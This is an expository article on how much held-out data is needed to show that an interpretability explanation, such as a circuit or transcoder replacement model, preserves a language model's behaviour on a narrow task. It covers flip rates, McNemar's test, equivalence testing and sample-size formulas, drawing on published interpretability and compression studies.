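# How much held-out data it takes to show that an explanation preserves a model's behaviour on a narrow task

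## What is being validated, and what must the sample show?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal workings of neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers usually present a simpler object, such as a short list of the network's parts, and claim that it behaves as the full network does on a stated task. They check this claim on a set of test items, often a few dozen or a few hundred. How much a set of that size can establish depends on the exact claim, and researchers use "faithful" for several different claims.

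The *original model* is the trained network whose behaviour someone wants to explain. An *explanation* is any simpler object that supposedly behaves like it on the task. *Faithfulness* is how closely their outputs match over a stated population of inputs and interventions. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a network's internal values while it runs.

### Circuits and ablation

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately.

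Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ...", a competent model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the circuit that Wang and colleagues published for it in 2023 among the work that extended the study of circuits to language models. The task is narrow enough that a short program can generate as many prompts as needed by changing the names, the place and the object, and the right answer is always clear. An *item* is one such prompt with its scoring rule, for example "correct if the model ranks Mary above John".

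A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components that, according to its discoverers, carries out the task when the rest is ablated. To *ablate* a component is to overwrite its output with zero, with an average, or with the value it had on another input. To test a circuit for the Mary and John task, a researcher might nominate twenty attention heads and run the model on a prompt. She lets those heads compute as usual and overwrites the output of every other head with its average over a set of reference prompts. If the model still ranks Mary above John, the circuit has reproduced the right answer on that prompt, and she moves on to the next.

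When ablation replaces activations with an average, the choice of average is part of the claim being validated. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines an attention head in a task with a repeated name. In a 160-million-parameter model, the head directs 93% of its attention from the last position to the second mention of that name, and its output lowers the name's score. The paper ablates with two averages, one over the evaluation prompts, computed separately for each template, and one over control prompts in which no name repeats. An average over prompts from a single template keeps whatever those prompts have in common and removes only what differs between them. An average over the control prompts removes more, including any signal that a name has occurred twice, so a circuit might pass with one average and fail with the other.

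Ablation can also run in the opposite direction, by removing the components that supposedly matter, keeping everything else, and checking whether the behaviour breaks. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) does this for small logic tasks such as AND-OR, with 200 fixed examples per task. In one trained network, accuracy fell on all five combined tasks after overwriting the components that those tasks needed but that the circuits for the simpler tasks did not contain. Accuracy on the simpler tasks stayed between 0.995 and 1.000, which is at most one error per task.

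### Replacement models and the figure of one half

A circuit consists of the original model's own parts. A *replacement model* is a runnable version of the original in which interpretable or simpler parts replace some of the old ones. These are usually the MLP layers, because their individual neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explored using transcoders for this purpose. A transcoder is a wider layer, trained to approximate an MLP's output from its input, in which only a few units are active at a time. Many of these units, called features, correspond to something a person can name.

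Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version. Each feature reads from the network at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the network's internal state at layer $\ell$, the transcoder computes feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and then an estimate $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ of the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$:

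$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The $W$ matrices hold learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on the number and strength of active features.

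The full replacement model is the original network with its attention layers unchanged and every MLP output replaced by $\hat{y}^{\ell}$. This is a severe test because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so the transcoder has to work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer model had ten million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, but the full replacement model matched the original's most likely next token on only 50% of prompts.

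That 50% was measured on filtered prompts, though it is often taken as a figure for general text. Ameisen and colleagues drew the prompts from an open dataset in the style of pretraining text, but kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" tokens. Unfiltered text would also include easy tokens, which would probably raise the rate, and tokens the original model gets wrong, which would probably lower it because many are presumably close calls between several candidates.

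This number does not seem to have a direct successor. Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still quote about 50%. Newer work on transcoders tends to report other quantities. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and reached a "replacement score" of 0.617. That score is the share of influence on a prediction that flows through features rather than error terms, so it does not represent a rise in the match rate from 50% to 62%. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) score replacement models mainly by KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

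The closest thing to a recent match rate comes from a narrow setting. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that store and retrieve facts about a user. They report that the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's top prediction 98.7% of the time. The gap between 50% and 98.7% does not measure progress, because the models differ, Mao and colleagues' transcoders work layer by layer, and their prompts end in fixed formatting after which few continuations make sense. For one of the three operations, the next token is always one of four commands.

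Average loss, the penalty a language model incurs for assigning low probability to the actual next token, shows much the same harm from replacement on general text. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) replaced a single MLP in the 160-million-parameter model Pythia and found that the loss rose to that of an earlier version trained on only 25% of the data. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into small pieces, only some of which should matter on a given input. The original model's loss was 2.71, and the split version's was between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on which pieces the test removed. An increase to 3.02 is more serious than it looks, because the original model had already reached that loss after 8% of its training.

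Substitution degrades the model too much to support a claim that the replacement behaves like the original everywhere, but a claim about the Mary and John task could still be supported. A narrow task therefore gives an explanation its best chance of being right, though agreement on that task does not guarantee agreement on another.

For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also build a *local* replacement model, which freezes the attention patterns at their original values and adds back the transcoder's error at every layer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that the local version preserves the original MLP outputs, whereas the full version substitutes for them. The local model's output on its own prompt is identical to the original model's by construction, so these matches are not evidence that the explanation preserves the model's behaviour, however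 many prompts are tested.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The weakest claim is that the explanation and the original model have equal average accuracy. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) gives an example from image classification, where accuracy stayed nearly identical or improved slightly when transcoder output replaced only the summary token's activations. Two models with equal accuracy can still differ in which items they get right. The share of items that exactly one of them gets right is the *flip rate*, which cannot be worked out from average accuracy alone. If each model gets 90% of items right, the flip rate is 0% when their errors fall on the same items and 20% when none of their errors overlap.

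A stronger claim is that the explanation gives the same output as the model on nearly every item. The 50% and 98.7% figures both measure this. Agreement on outputs is slightly stricter than an absence of flips, because two models can both be wrong but name different wrong words. The two are equivalent when the only choices are Mary and John. Item-by-item agreement also gives useful support for the weaker claim. If two models disagree on 2% of items, their accuracies can differ by at most two percentage points, but models with similar accuracies can still disagree on many items.

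Filtering the items makes the two claims hard to tell apart. Zhuo and colleagues, like Ameisen and colleagues, keep only prompts that the original model gets right, and Mao and colleagues trace circuits only on correct instances. The original scores 100% on such a sample, so an explanation cannot score higher, and every disagreement counts against it. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain successes, but the result then applies only to items the original gets right and does not show whether the explanation reproduces the original's mistakes.

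The strongest claim is that making the same internal change to the explanation and to the original model has the same effect on both. Agreement on ordinary inputs does not establish this, because two different mechanisms can produce the same word. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which their transcoder collapses a chain of mutually reinforcing features for Copenhagen and Denmark into a single early step. If the original model uses the chain, the explanation reaches the right answer by the wrong mechanism. They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later the effects were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences compounded badly over further layers. So a replacement model that matches the original's output perfectly on the prompt it was built for can still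 respond differently to interventions.

At 0.6 billion parameters, Mao and colleagues' replacement model agreed with the original on 98.7% of top predictions, but this agreement did not establish which of its parts produced those predictions. For two of the three memory operations, removing the ten features that their method had identified as the circuit had no detectably larger effect than removing ten random ones.

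Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter test. Their explanation implies that the pieces it marks as unimportant on an input can be removed in any combination without much harm, so they use an optimiser to search for the most harmful combination. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160. They call reconstruction quality necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition, and they doubt that complete robustness to such a search would be desirable. It seems unsettled how hard the search should be.

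An intervention test can be small and still be specific. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model first names the owner of something, then reads a register that links names to locker codes and gives that owner's code. The experimenters replaced the internal state behind the owner's name with the state from a run with a different owner, which changed the code the model gave. They predicted that the change travelled through the attention patterns of layers 20 to 27, a range they had chosen using separate development data. Restoring the original patterns brought back the original code in 71 of 72 cases, and installing the altered patterns in an untouched run reproduced the altered code in 71 of 72. Both predictions held in 70 cases. Each item in such a test is an input paired with an intervention, and the result generalises only to interventions drawn in the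 same way.

The claim one needs to validate depends on how the explanation will be used. Equal accuracy may be enough for someone who wants a substitute that takes less compute than the original model. Predicting what the original will do on particular inputs requires item-by-item agreement, and predicting the effect of an edit to its internals requires evidence from interventions.

### The statistical vocabulary and a running example

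Suppose a researcher tests an explanation for a narrow task like the Mary and John one on 200 *held-out* items, meaning items not used to find, tune or choose the explanation. The original model and the explanation each get 180 right. Both are right on 168 items, both are wrong on 8, only the original is right on 12, and only the explanation is right on the other 12. The *net difference* in accuracy is zero, but the flip rate is 24 out of 200, or 12%.

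The numbers are invented, but the sample size is typical. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* uses 200 examples per task. Shabalin and Piotrowski compute their graph scores on 30 prompts, and *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* has 72 cases. *DifFRACT* (2026), which replaces all 32 MLPs of an image generator, uses 512 prompts. Samples are small partly because each prompt takes a lot of computation. Zhuo and colleagues describe 100 prompts as a substantial evaluation because each requires a full run of the replacement model and then a calculation over every active feature.

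The *population* is all the items the claim is about, and the *sample* is the part of it that someone tests. A sentence template that takes two different names from a list of 100, one of 20 places and one of 20 objects generates 100 × 99 × 20 × 20 prompts, or 3.96 million, of which a researcher might test 200. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating test questions as random draws from a larger unseen population, even when no list of that population exists. The accuracy on the sample is then an estimate of the accuracy over the population, which is what matters.

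The *standard error* is the typical distance between the estimate and the population value, over repeated random samples of the same size. For a proportion $p$ on $n$ independent items, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 90% accuracy on 200 items, this is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/200}$, or about 2.1 percentage points. Because $n$ is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

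A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that captures the population value in 95% of repeated samples. The usual formula, which Miller also gives, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the original model's accuracy, this gives 85.8% to 94.2%. The formula assumes that the items are independent and that there are reasonably many of them, and either assumption may not hold on a narrow task.

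A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated hypothesis, usually that there is no difference, were true. If the explanation and the original were equally accurate over the population, each flip would favour either one with equal probability, like a fair coin toss. Had the 24 flips split 18 to 6 instead of 12 to 12, the p-value would be about 0.02, because a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven, in either direction, in about one of every 44 sets of 24 tosses. The even split gives a p-value of 1, which is weaker evidence of equal accuracy than it may appear.

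*Power* is the probability that a test succeeds when the claim it is meant to support is true. Suppose the researcher would be satisfied with an explanation that agrees with the original on 99% of the population, but accepts one only if it agrees on all 200 test items. An explanation that agrees on exactly 99% of the population passes with probability $0.99^{200}$, so the test's power is about 13%. She would reject this acceptable explanation roughly seven times out of eight.

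## Why does finding no difference not show that behaviour is preserved?

A researcher who requires an explanation to agree with the original model on every test item will often reject a good one. A less strict procedure is to accept the explanation if a significance test finds no difference between its accuracy and the model's. But she will then accept some bad explanations, and the fewer items she tests, the more of them she will accept.

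### Flips that cancel

The running example, with its 200 held-out items, fits in a two-by-two table:

| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation right | 168 | 12 |
| Explanation wrong | 12 | 8 |

Let $b$ be the number of items that only the original gets right, $c$ the number that only the explanation gets right, and $n$ the total. The 168 items that both get right add equally to both accuracies, and the 8 that both get wrong add nothing to either, so neither group affects the difference:

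$$\text{net difference} = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

The net difference is what remains after flips in opposite directions cancel, as the 12 and 12 do here.

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from model compression, mostly quantization, which saves memory by storing a network's numbers with fewer bits. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered public item-by-item results for 1,707 pairs, each a compressed model and its original on the same benchmark task. The median flip rate was 12%, and the median net difference in accuracy, ignoring its sign, was 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy was identical in 145 pairs, but 128 of those pairs still had flips.

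In the most extreme of these, a set of 198 high-school geography questions, the compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 34 right that the original had missed. Both models scored 42.9%, although about a third of the answers had flipped between right and wrong. Singh warns that exact ties are more likely on small sets and that this one is in the noisier part of the atlas. The median flip rate among all 145 pairs was 7.2%.

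Even the flip rate misses changes that don't affect whether an answer is scored right or wrong. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) compressed a seven-billion-parameter model to 4 bits and tested it on questions about everyday physics. Accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7%, while 4.84% of the items flipped. Matching the original's next-token probabilities would require moving 56% of the compressed model's probability to other tokens. The 56% is for the first token after the prompt, while accuracy came from scoring whole answers, so the two figures measure different things. Even so, an explanation could match the original's score on nearly every item while giving very different next-token probabilities.

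### McNemar's test

The two models' accuracies are not independent, because both models answer the same items and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Testing whether the accuracies differ by combining a separate standard error for each would ignore this dependence. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for such paired results in 1947.

Give each item a value $D$: +1 if only the explanation is right, −1 if only the original is right, and 0 otherwise. The net difference is the average of $D$. Since $D^2$ equals 1 on a flip and 0 elsewhere, the variance of $D$ is the flip rate $p_f$ minus the square of the true net difference. If the two models are equally accurate over the population, the second term is zero and the standard error of the net difference is $\sqrt{p_f/n}$. Dividing the observed net difference by its estimated standard error gives

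$$z = \frac{(c-b)/n}{\sqrt{(b+c)/n^2}} = \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

McNemar's statistic is the square of this, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$. Under equal accuracy, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The number of items cancels out, so the statistic depends only on how many flips there are and how unevenly they split.

In the running example, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.12/200}$, or 2.4 points. Wrongly treating the runs as independent would give 3.0 points. For an 18 to 6 split, the statistic is 6 and the approximate p-value is 0.014. The exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.023 and is safer with so few flips.

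Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use an exact one-sided version to find out whether compression has made a model less accurate. Their p-value is the probability that a fair coin tossed $b+c$ times would come up heads at least $b$ times:

$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

McNemar's test measures only the imbalance between flips for the worse and flips for the better, so two models with nearly the same flip rate can get opposite results. This happened in two of their cases, which both start from the same eight-billion-parameter model and use 25,282 items. One 8-bit version flipped 8.7% of the items, 1,095 for the worse and 1,106 for the better, which is no evidence of a loss. Another, which used 8-bit numbers only in the attention computation and its stored cache, flipped 9.0%, 1,241 for the worse and 1,042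 for the better. That is a net loss of 0.79 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.00002.

Kübler and colleagues put the most emphasis on detecting a loss of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model. Of 20,282 items, 453 flipped for the worse and 395 for the better. They present this as a confident detection, which seems a little strong. They combined the results across benchmarks in three ways, which gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, and their rule flags a model if any of the three is below 0.05. Such a rule could in principle raise false alarms up to 15% of the time, though the rate was usually lower in their simulations. The rule also flags an 8-bit version of the smaller model that lost only 0.11 points, although pooling all of that model's items gives a p-value of 0.21.

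They also give a formula for the test's power, where $\delta$ is the true loss of accuracy and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

$$\text{power} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(1.645 - \delta\sqrt{n/p_f}\right)$$

If the true loss were 0.3 points, the 70-billion-parameter test would have a power of about 67%. Even repeating the test on 20,000 fresh items would miss that loss about one time in three.

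### How often a model disagrees with itself

Some flips come from rounding rather than from compression or an explanation. Computers round the result of each arithmetic step, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ very slightly from $a+(b+c)$. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and which other prompts the machine is processing at the same time. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference occasionally changes which one the model picks.

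Kübler and colleagues ran the same eight-billion-parameter model twice with the same command and random sampling switched off. The two runs disagreed on 1.3% of items, with 163 flips one way and 168 the other. Using one processor instead of eight, a different type of processor, or different serving software should in theory have left the output unchanged, but each change flipped between 2.4% and 2.8% of items.

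The average does not show how much the tasks differed. All but 3 of the 331 flips in the repeated run came from a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, where the flip rate was 6.6%. Four of the six benchmarks had no flips. Solutions to mathematics problems are long, and one changed token can presumably change the rest of a solution.

Comparing the original with itself therefore gives a noise floor for the flip rate. On a task like the Mary and John one, where the answer is a single token, the floor is probably close to zero. It still needs measuring, because an explanation is usually run through extra code that intercepts the network's internal values, perhaps at a different numerical precision. The fairest baseline is the original run through the same code with nothing ablated or replaced. If this baseline flips 1% of items, an explanation with a 1% flip rate matches the original about as well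 as the original matches itself.

Kübler and colleagues conclude from these harmless flips that a compressed model should not be judged by its flip rate. Dutta and colleagues, who proposed counting flips in compressed models in 2024, had suggested that a rate of 5% can be significant. The 8-bit version with 1,095 and 1,106 flips would fail at that threshold, although it lost no accuracy. This is a good objection if the goal is a smaller model of the same quality. It is much weaker for an explanation that is supposed to predict the original model's answer on each item, because every flip above the noise floor is then a wrong prediction, whichever model gave the right answer.

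### Why small samples let almost anything through

The even split in the running example has a p-value of 1, but the 95% confidence interval for the net difference runs from −4.8 to +4.8 points. The explanation could still be four points less accurate than the original model over the whole population.

The power formula shows how often the test would miss a real loss. If the explanation is truly two points less accurate, with the same 200 items and 12% flip rate, the power is about 20%, so the researcher would find no significant difference about four times out of five. For a five-point loss, the power is 65% with 200 items and 27% with 50.

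Power also falls as the flip rate rises, because flips in both directions add noise. With 200 items and a five-point loss in accuracy, power is about 72% if a tenth of the items flip and 36% if three tenths do. So if two explanations lose the same amount of accuracy, the one that changes more of the original model's answers is more likely to pass.

If an explanation and the original model disagree on too few items, the test cannot find a significant difference. Suppose they disagree on four of 50 items, and the original is right on all four while the explanation is wrong. The explanation is eight points less accurate on the sample, but a fair coin comes up heads four times in a row with probability 1/16, so the one-sided p-value is 0.0625 and the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level.

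*Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) reports finding no difference and interprets the result correctly. The paper compares the segment boundaries it proposes for language models with randomly placed ones. All eight tests, with a sample size of 20, gave a p-value of 1.00. A footnote explicitly attributes this to insufficient power, not to the proposed and random boundaries being equivalent.

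With a very large sample, by contrast, even an effect far too small to matter can differ significantly from chance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, notes that this will happen with its more than eleven thousand paired trials. So instead of only testing whether the effect is zero, it reports the smallest margin around chance that the data show the effect falls within.

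A model can be detectably different from the original and still be close enough for most purposes. In the case where Kübler and colleagues found a loss of 0.79 points, the 90% confidence interval is roughly 0.5 to 1.1 points. McNemar's test detects this difference with great confidence, but anyone who had already decided that a two-point loss was immaterial could accept the model just as confidently.

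Singh applied both questions to the whole atlas, with a two-point margin for equivalence and a p-value below 0.05 on the exact McNemar test for a detectable difference:

| | Community compressions of 2023-era models | One vendor's compressions of newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,398 | 309 |
| Demonstrably within two points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Detectably different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

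Of the 1,707 pairs, 1,207 (71%) fall in the last row. A researcher who took "no significant difference" to mean "equivalent" would have accepted all of them without adequate evidence. The counts also imply that 11 pairs were both within two points and detectably different. The newer compressions disturb the models much less, with a median flip rate of 4.8% against 13.7% for the older ones. But a larger share of them end up undecided, because real differences are harder to detect and most of the test sets are still too small to show that the differences are within two points.

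### A circuit test in which equivalence is the null hypothesis

The same problem arises less obviously in interpretability. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) ran statistical tests on six published circuits. Two come from small networks compiled from short programs, so the true circuit is known. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers. One of these performs the Mary and John task, and another, the greater-than circuit, completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

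Their equivalence test uses a graded score for each item, such as how strongly a model favours Mary over John. Let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score minus the full model's score. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0: \left|\,P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < \epsilon$$

With the paper's choice of $\epsilon = 0.1$, equivalence means that the circuit outscores the model on between 40% and 60% of the population. The test assumes equivalence at the outset, and a circuit passes unless the data reject that assumption. (A caption in the paper describes a tick as a rejected null, but the text shows that a tick for equivalence is a pass.) A standard equivalence test instead requires the data to rule out a difference larger than the margin.

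A circuit is therefore more likely to pass when it is tested on fewer items. If a circuit does as badly as possible, scoring below the model on every one of $n$ items, the paper's p-value formula reduces to $0.6^n + 0.4^n$. For six items this is 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so no circuit can fail with six items or fewer.

The effect persists at more realistic sample sizes. The Mary and John circuit outscored the full model on 24% of inputs. If that were its true rate, it would pass the test about 74% of the time with 20 items and about 4% of the time with 100. A researcher could therefore make a circuit that would probably fail likely to pass by testing it on 20 items instead of 100.

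All four circuits from trained transformers failed the test. The Mary and John circuit outscored the model on 24% of inputs, and the other three did so on 10%, 7% and 3%. These failures are good evidence against equivalence, because the test treats a circuit as equivalent unless the data show otherwise. For the same reason, a pass would have been much weaker evidence of equivalence. Shi and colleagues describe passing any of their strict tests as "a notable achievement", but they acknowledge that they did not study how often the test passes a circuit that is not equivalent.

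Their independence test has the same structure. It assumes that, once the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining model is statistically independent of the full model's, and a circuit passes if the test does not reject this assumption. One trained-transformer circuit, which completes repeated sequences, passed with a p-value of 0.67. Its dataset has 40 stretches of text, so low power might partly explain this result.

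The equivalence test also uses only the sign of $\Delta$. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every item fails, while one that scores far too high on half the items and far too low on the rest passes. The test also breaks down when scores tie. The two compiled circuits reproduce their networks exactly, so $\Delta$ is never above zero and the formula, taken literally, would reject a perfect copy. Shi and colleagues list these two as passing and note that the sign test does not apply to them. Right-or-wrong scoring would cause the same problem on most narrow tasks. In the running example, 176 of the 200 items are ties.

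### What beating random circuits shows

Shi and colleagues also have a test that puts the burden of proof on the circuit. They build 100 random circuits by tracing random paths through the network from input to output, and count how many are less faithful than the candidate circuit. The null hypothesis is that the candidate beats fewer than 90% of random circuits. To reject it at the 5% level, the candidate must beat at least 96 of the 100.

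Shi and colleagues note that the original work on the Mary and John circuit reported a faithfulness score of 0.2, which is hard to interpret without a point of comparison. Random circuits provide one, and both this circuit and the greater-than circuit were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model. Even a very large random set of connections is likely to miss something the task needs, so the discoverers had evidently found parts that matter.

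But the Mary and John circuit passed this test and failed the equivalence test, so a circuit can be much better than random and still fall well short of the model. How easy the test is to pass depends on the task and the metric. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that random circuits had faithfulness scores of about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks. A circuit that scored 0.3 on those benchmarks could beat nearly all the random circuits and still reproduce little of what the model does.

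Beating random circuits also doesn't show which circuit is the right one. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the Mary and John circuit, and about half of those from the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Many different sets of connections would presumably beat random circuits.

The sample size reported for such a test can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing an explanation with explanations of networks whose computation has been randomised, for example by redrawing the weights. With $B$ randomised networks, the smallest p-value the test can produce is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. Using more randomised networks sharpens the comparison with randomness but adds no test items, so the estimate of how closely the explanation matches the original model becomes no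 more precise.

### What published claims of equivalence report

Compression researchers have claimed to preserve behaviour for longer than interpretability researchers have, and with far more data. Singh audited 17 published statements that a compressed model is as good as its original, taken from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, of which 16 were eligible. None of the 16 had a numerical margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches", and the other six cited a figure measured afterwards. None came with published item-by-item results for the tasks it covered, so outsiders could not count how many answers had flipped.

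Five of the 16 claims could not be assessed numerically, because too little was reported or the metric has no right and wrong answers. Ten of the other 11 had enough items to support a claim of equivalence within two points, and the eleventh was borderline. Singh had to estimate the flip rates for this from the atlas, since no source reported one, and cautions that 16 claims are not a basis for estimating how common these practices are. Still, the claims mostly lacked a declared margin and open data, and only rarely lacked enough items. Their test sets ranged from 1,838 to 42,701 items. Few interpretability papers have test sets that large, and many use only 30 to about 500 prompts.

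The flip rates in the atlas may not apply to explanations, so anyone who proposes an explanation has to measure its flip rate directly. The atlas covers quantized models, mostly ones that volunteers chose to submit to a public leaderboard, and even among these the median flip rate varies by benchmark from 3.4% to 14.1%. Quantization slightly changes almost every number in a network, whereas a circuit leaves out most of the network's components. The replacement models described earlier, with agreement rates of 50% and 98.7%, suggest that explanations vary far more than compressed models do.

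The cancellation may not carry over either. When researchers test only on items that the original model gets right, $c$ is zero by construction and the net loss equals the flip rate. The null hypothesis of McNemar's test, that a flip is equally likely to go either way, then makes no sense because flips can go only one way. Apart from numerical noise, a single disagreement proves that the explanation is less accurate on that population, and only the size of the loss remains to be estimated.

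## How many items does an equivalence test need?

An *equivalence test* assumes that the explanation and the original model differ in accuracy by at least a stated *margin*, and the explanation passes only if the data rule this out. Before running the test, the researcher declares the margin, which is the largest difference they consider immaterial. A smaller sample makes a pass less likely, whereas it made a pass more likely in the circuit test that Shi and colleagues used. A researcher therefore gains nothing by collecting too little data.

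### Two one-sided tests

The standard procedure is TOST, short for two one-sided tests. SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics program, attributes it to Schuirmann (1987). Let $\delta$ be the true net difference over the population, $\hat\delta$ the observed one, $SE$ its standard error and $m$ the margin. One test tries to reject the hypothesis that the explanation is worse by the margin or more ($\delta \le -m$). The other tries to reject the hypothesis that it is better by the margin or more ($\delta \ge m$). At the 5% level, both succeed when

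$$\frac{\hat\delta + m}{SE} > 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m - \hat\delta}{SE} > 1.645$$

because a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. Rearranging the two conditions gives

$$-m < \hat\delta - 1.645\,SE \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\delta + 1.645\,SE < m$$

$\hat\delta \pm 1.645\,SE$ are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, so TOST passes exactly when this interval lies inside the margin. Campbell and Gustafson (2018) also use this fact in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*

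A 90% interval gives a 5% error rate because the true difference cannot be above $m$ and below $-m$ at once. At most one of the two hypotheses is therefore true, and the test of that one wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time.

In the running example, the 24 flips split evenly and the 90% interval runs from −4.0 to +4.0 points, so the explanation passes with a five-point margin and fails with a two-point margin. The pass is fragile, because if the flips had split 13 to 11, the observed difference would have been one point, the interval would have extended just past five points, and the explanation would have failed.

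### Deriving the number of items

TOST passes when the observed difference, ignoring its sign, is smaller than $m - 1.645\,SE$. Suppose the explanation is exactly as accurate as the original model over the population. Then $\hat\delta/SE$ is approximately standard normal, and

$$\text{power} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{SE} - 1.645\right) - 1$$

Write the desired power as $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the probability that an equally accurate explanation fails, and write $z_q$ for the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $q$. The power equals $1-\beta$ when $\Phi$ equals $1-\beta/2$, which requires $m/SE = z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2}$. With equal accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{p_f/n}$, where $p_f$ is the flip rate. Solving for $n$ gives

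$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2\; p_f}{m^2}$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$ and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.645 and 1.282, and the square of their sum is about 8.56.

With a 12% flip rate and a two-point margin, the formula gives $8.56 \times 0.12 / 0.02^2$, or about 2,570 items. At the same flip rate, a five-point margin requires about 411. The number of items is proportional to the flip rate, and halving the margin quadruples it.

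The same formula gives the smallest margin that a fixed number of items can support with 80% power. That margin is 7.2 points for 200 items and a 12% flip rate. The running example passed at five points only because its flips happened to split evenly. In repeated samples of 200, an explanation exactly as accurate as the model would pass at five points about 31% of the time. It would essentially never pass at two points, because the interval is too wide even when the observed difference is zero. A two-point test at this flip rate needs more than about 810 items to have any chance of passing.

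At the same flip rate, an interpretability test with 30 prompts can show equivalence to within 18.5 points, and one with 512 prompts to within 4.5 points. These figures assume independent items and use a normal approximation, which is doubtful for the smallest sets.

The derivation also covers graded scores, such as how strongly a model favours Mary over John. The variance of the item-by-item score differences replaces the flip rate, and the margin has to be in the same units as the score. Singh describes this extension but has not measured the variance for any graded score.

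### When the true difference is not zero

An explanation is rarely exactly as accurate as the original model. If the true difference is $\delta$, the observed difference is centred nearer to one end of the margin, and

$$\text{power} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m-\delta}{SE} - 1.645\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{m+\delta}{SE} - 1.645\right) - 1$$

A widely cited handbook by Chow, Shao and Wang, *Sample Size Calculations in Clinical Research*, gives a simpler formula, which Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Mean* reproduces. In the notation used here, it is

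$$n = \left(\sigma\,\frac{z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2}}{m - |\delta|}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. At a true difference of zero, $\sigma^2$ is the flip rate and the formula reduces to the one derived above. The next table applies both methods to a 12% flip rate and a two-point margin, with 80% power.

| True difference | Items, from the power formula | Items, from the handbook formula |
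|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,570 | 2,570 |
| 0.5 points | 3,350 | 4,570 |
| 1 point | 7,400 | 10,300 |
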